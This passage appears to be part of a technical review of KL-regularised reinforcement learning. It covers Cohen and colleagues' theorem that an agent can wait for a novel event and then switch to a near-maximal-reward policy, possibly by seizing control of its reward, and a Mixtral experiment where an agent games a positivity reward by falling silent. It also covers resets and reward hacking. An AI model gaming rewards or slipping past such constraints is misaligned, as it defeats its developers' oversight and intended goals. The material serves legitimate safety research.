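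Suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain button, and an imitator gives that action a probability of 0.01. The KL divergence from the operator to the imitator is only 0.01, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent that always presses the button has a divergence of 4.6 from the imitator, which a moderate budget allows, but its divergence from the operator is infinite. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two small divergences do not bound the third.

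Imitation learning controls the wrong direction for this purpose. It penalises a model heavily for ruling out something the person does, and only lightly for allowing something the person never does. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives a simple formula for such an imitator. With A possible actions, it gives each action a probability of

(times the expert took it in this state + 1) / (visits to this state + A)

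If the expert visited a state 98 times and always took the first of two actions, the imitator gives the second a probability of 0.01. In a state the expert never visited, it gives each action a probability of one-half. The paper proves that the divergence from the expert to the imitator shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the divergence in that direction was already small in the button example.

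Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could describe the demonstrator's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that fits the data can be altered by adding an instruction to switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward when some event E first happens. Because E has never happened, the original and altered programs have made identical predictions so far. They therefore fit the data equally well, and the imitator still gives the altered program some weight.

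The weight the altered programs keep depends on the length of the extra instruction. If it takes 20 bits, they keep about a millionth of the total. When E happens, the agent can adopt their behaviour permanently for a one-off KL penalty of about 13.9 nats. The penalty is the same however long the agent then acts, and whether or not the demonstrator would ever behave that way.

More training data helps very little. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain that have never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. An agent under a fixed lifetime budget could wait for such an event.

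Like the theorem on heavy-tailed errors, this one proves only that such a policy exists within the budget. The result is worrying only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the agent could get it by seizing control of its own reward. The ideal imitator is also impossible to compute. Cohen and colleagues reply that it represents extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about imitators that come closer to the ideal.

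Replacing KL with total variation, which measures how much probability is moved, would be worse. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that gain probability are provably those with the highest expected proxy reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person. A limit of 0.01 lets the agent, 1% of the time, take an action that the person never takes, whereas a KL limit forbids that action.

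### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Mixtral played the student. After each reply from the student, the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Mixtral was also the reference, and the agent's network had a built-in limit of 10 or 20 on the KL divergence over the whole conversation.

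With a KL limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the agent's first few turns. After that, staying silent added very little, because Mixtral assigns a high probability to silence once a conversation has gone quiet. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10, it could carry out only part of this strategy.

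When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the agent 85% of the time with total divergence limited to 10, and 89% of the time with a limit of 20. In longer conversations with the same total limits, the agent sent empty messages as often as in shorter ones at 10 and more often at 20, although the divergence per token was lower. A small divergence per token is therefore a poor sign that a long conversation is safe.

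A divergence of 10 again corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, and infer that the agent is further from real people than from Mixtral. That is a reasonable guess, but they could not measure the agent's divergence from real people. The experiment also relied on an obvious flaw in the reward, and silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment supports only part of the theorem's argument, the claim that simple behaviours add little divergence from an imitator. The researchers did only seven training runs, and discarded one of the four with the smaller limit because that agent had learned too little.

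### Asking for help

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every model of the demonstrator that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and another gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The pessimistic imitator uses (0.5, 0.3, 0) and asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time.

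If the correct model is on the list, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person does. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Under such a limit, the agent can't do anything the person would never do.

The drawback is that people have to stay available to help. An earlier theorem shows that if the agent's probability of asking for help is cubed at each step, the sum of those cubes over all time is finite. The probability must therefore fall to zero, but the agent may still ask many times. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem and still produce about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps. If the plausible models disagree completely, the agent can do nothing without help. Staying close to human behaviour also limits how far the agent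 can surpass people.

Nobody yet has a practical way to build this imitator for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. Several trained models could approximate the list, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

### Learning from a log of past decisions

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log, such as a hospital's treatment records, and cannot try anything new. The natural reference is the policy that produced the log.

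Coverage describes how well the log represents what a new policy would do. A simple measure is the largest ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the log's, over all states and actions. If the new policy would choose a treatment 10% of the time, but that treatment makes up only 0.1% of the records, the ratio is at least 100. The average squared error in estimated values can then be 100 times as large under the new policy as it is on the log. If the log contains no record of the treatment, the ratio is infinite.

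An offline agent can't correct its estimates by trying the actions it overrates, so it does better to stay near actions whose results it has seen.

Distance from the log is a crude measure of this risk. Suppose a hospital gives each of two drugs half the time, and 10,000 records show clearly that one works better. Always giving the better drug only doubles its frequency, so the records are still good evidence about that policy. But a strong KL penalty would keep the agent prescribing both.

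Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use an adversary that takes the evidence into account. The agent proposes a policy, and a second network, the critic, chooses a value function f to minimise

average of (f for the agent's action − f for the logged action) + β·(inconsistency of f with the data)

The average is over states in the log. A larger β makes the critic fit the data more closely, which makes the method less pessimistic. The agent then chooses the policy that maximises the first term, given the critic's response.

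This method is guaranteed to do at least as well as the policy that produced the log. If the agent copies that policy, the first term is zero whatever the critic chooses, so the agent's best score is at least zero. The critic can choose the true value function, which is perfectly consistent with the data and makes the first term proportional to the agent's real gain. Since the critic minimises the score, the score can't exceed that gain. The real gain is therefore at least zero at every β.

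Comparing with the log matters when the value of the logged policy is uncertain. Suppose a clinic always gives treatment A, which could be worth anything from 2 to 8 given the data, and other evidence puts treatment B at exactly 3. An agent that maximises its worst-case reward switches to B, and loses 5 if A is worth 8, while one that maximises its worst-case gain over the clinic stays with A.

The guarantee assumes unlimited data, a critic that can represent the true values, and an agent that can represent the policy behind the log. With N records, the agent may fall short of the guarantee by an amount that shrinks at best as 1/√N. Cheng and colleagues also show that, with a suitable β, the method competes with any policy that the log covers well. However, the statistical part of its shortfall against such a policy shrinks only as 1/∛N, so halving that part takes eight times as much data.

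The method was tested on a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. The table gives the scores for four logs. The new method's scores are medians of ten training runs.

| Log | Policy behind the log | Plain imitation | Cheng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, mixed-quality data | 14.8 | 11.3 | 92.5 |
| Hopping robot, medium-quality data | 44.2 | 29.0 | 85.6 |
| Hand turning a pen, human data | 207.8 | 34.4 | 53.1 |
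| Hand opening a door, human data | 28.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In the first two rows, the agent does far better than the policy it learned from. In the last two, it does much worse than the human demonstrators, as did every other offline method compared. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their network could not represent the demonstrators' behaviour, which would break an assumption of the proof. They also chose β for each log by testing agents in the simulator, which a hospital could not do as freely.

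### Learning a better reference

A designer can let the reference learn along with the agent. Suppose a robot must go left in one task and right in another. If the reference is given the task, it learns to match the agent exactly. The penalty then falls to zero, and so does the protection, because the guarantee covers no fall in the reward for an action that the reference always takes. If the reference isn't given the task, it learns to choose each direction half the time. The agent's penalty is then 0.69τ, and its guarantee covers a fall of up to 0.69τ in the reward for the correct direction. Some restriction on the reference's information is therefore necessary, which *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) calls information asymmetry.

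When a program can check answers, a regulariser can instead use only the reference's correct answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a penalty that compares the reference's correct answers with the trained model's. Suppose the reference solves a problem by one method 6% of the time, by another 4% of the time, and otherwise fails. A model that always succeeds, using the methods in the ratio 6 to 4, has an ordinary KL divergence of 2.3 from the reference, but the new penalty is zero. If the model stops using the second method, the new penalty becomes infinite. The model is therefore not penalised for becoming correct, but if the checker accepts one of the reference's cheats, the penalty preserves that too.

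### Resetting the reference

A fixed reference can hold a model back in a long training run. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions for about 16,000 GPU hours. As the model moved away from its starting point, the KL term came to dominate the objective and progress slowed. They replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model several times, usually when test scores fell or stopped improving. Scores on programming problems once dropped sharply, then recovered after a reset. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's state, so the experiment does not show how much the new reference contributed.

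The penalty weight was only 0.0001, while most rewards lay between 0 and 1. At that weight, the adversary can subtract only 0.001 from the reward for an answer that has become 22,000 times as likely. The penalty may have steadied the training, but it gave almost no protection against a wrong reward, even before the first reset.

The effect of a reset on the guarantee follows from the closed form. Each round multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/τ), so after t complete rounds

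π(a) ∝ π0(a)·exp(t·r(a)/τ)

A single round with a penalty weight of τ/t would produce the same policy. Ten rounds at τ = 1 are equivalent to one at τ = 0.1, which gives the policy (0.953, 0.047) in the example with rewards 1.1 and 0.8 and a uniform reference. This policy's guaranteed reward over the original set of altered rewards is 0.583, compared with 0.961 after the first round.

The KL divergence in the training log doesn't show the total drift from the original reference. In the tenth round, the logged divergence is only 0.002, because the reference has moved too, while the divergence from the original reference is 0.502. A developer who resets the reference can still measure the divergence from the original, and probably should.

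Resets can also bring back an error that the penalty had suppressed. The reference distribution takes the worthless action one time in 1,000, and the proxy overrates it by 10. At τ = 10, the agent takes this action only 0.27% of the time without resets. With resets, the share is 13% after five rounds, 52% after seven and 96% after ten. Resets don't help with a good action that the original reference distribution never takes.

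### Why resets can still help

The argument for resets is mostly about training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, list ProRL, DeepSeek and Kimi among the training procedures that use them. They study how many samples a model needs, on average, to produce a best answer. Ordinary training can make this number grow enormously while the average reward rises, because a common, nearly best answer can gain probability faster than a rare, best one, which then becomes even rarer. In their example, the starting model needs at most six samples, yet the number of training steps needed to reach a target reward grows exponentially as the target approaches the maximum. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-perfect performance is too weak to keep the best answer from losing probability.

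With resets, each round can use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. If every round is exact, the shortfall from the maximum reward after t rounds is at most τ·log(C)/t, where C is the starting model's average number of samples. With C = 6 and τ = 1, 18 rounds are enough to bring the shortfall below 0.1. But Huang and colleagues assume the reward is correct, so in their analysis faster progress towards its maximum is always good.

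*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested resets with a flawed reward. The models summarised online posts, and a stronger reward model served as the true reward. For one model with a billion parameters, resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62% to 78%. The share rose by 8 and 16 percentage points for two of the other three models and fell slightly for the fourth. For the billion-parameter model, no fixed penalty weight matched the result with resets, although in theory a smaller weight leads to the same policy.

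The difference must therefore come from the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues found that when they kept training after the reward had levelled off, the model settled in regions where small changes to its parameters barely changed the reward, and where the proxy was more accurate. Each reset then started from such a region. On a second task, general instruction-following, resets were slightly better than a fixed penalty for one model size and worse for the other two.

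They then dropped the reference and penalised the size of the training gradient, which favours these flat regions directly. On the second task, the gradient penalty beat both resets and the KL penalty at all three sizes, the latter by up to 6 percentage points. The gradient penalty protects only against errors that appear as sharp peaks in the proxy, so a proxy that overrates a broad class of answers could still mislead the model.
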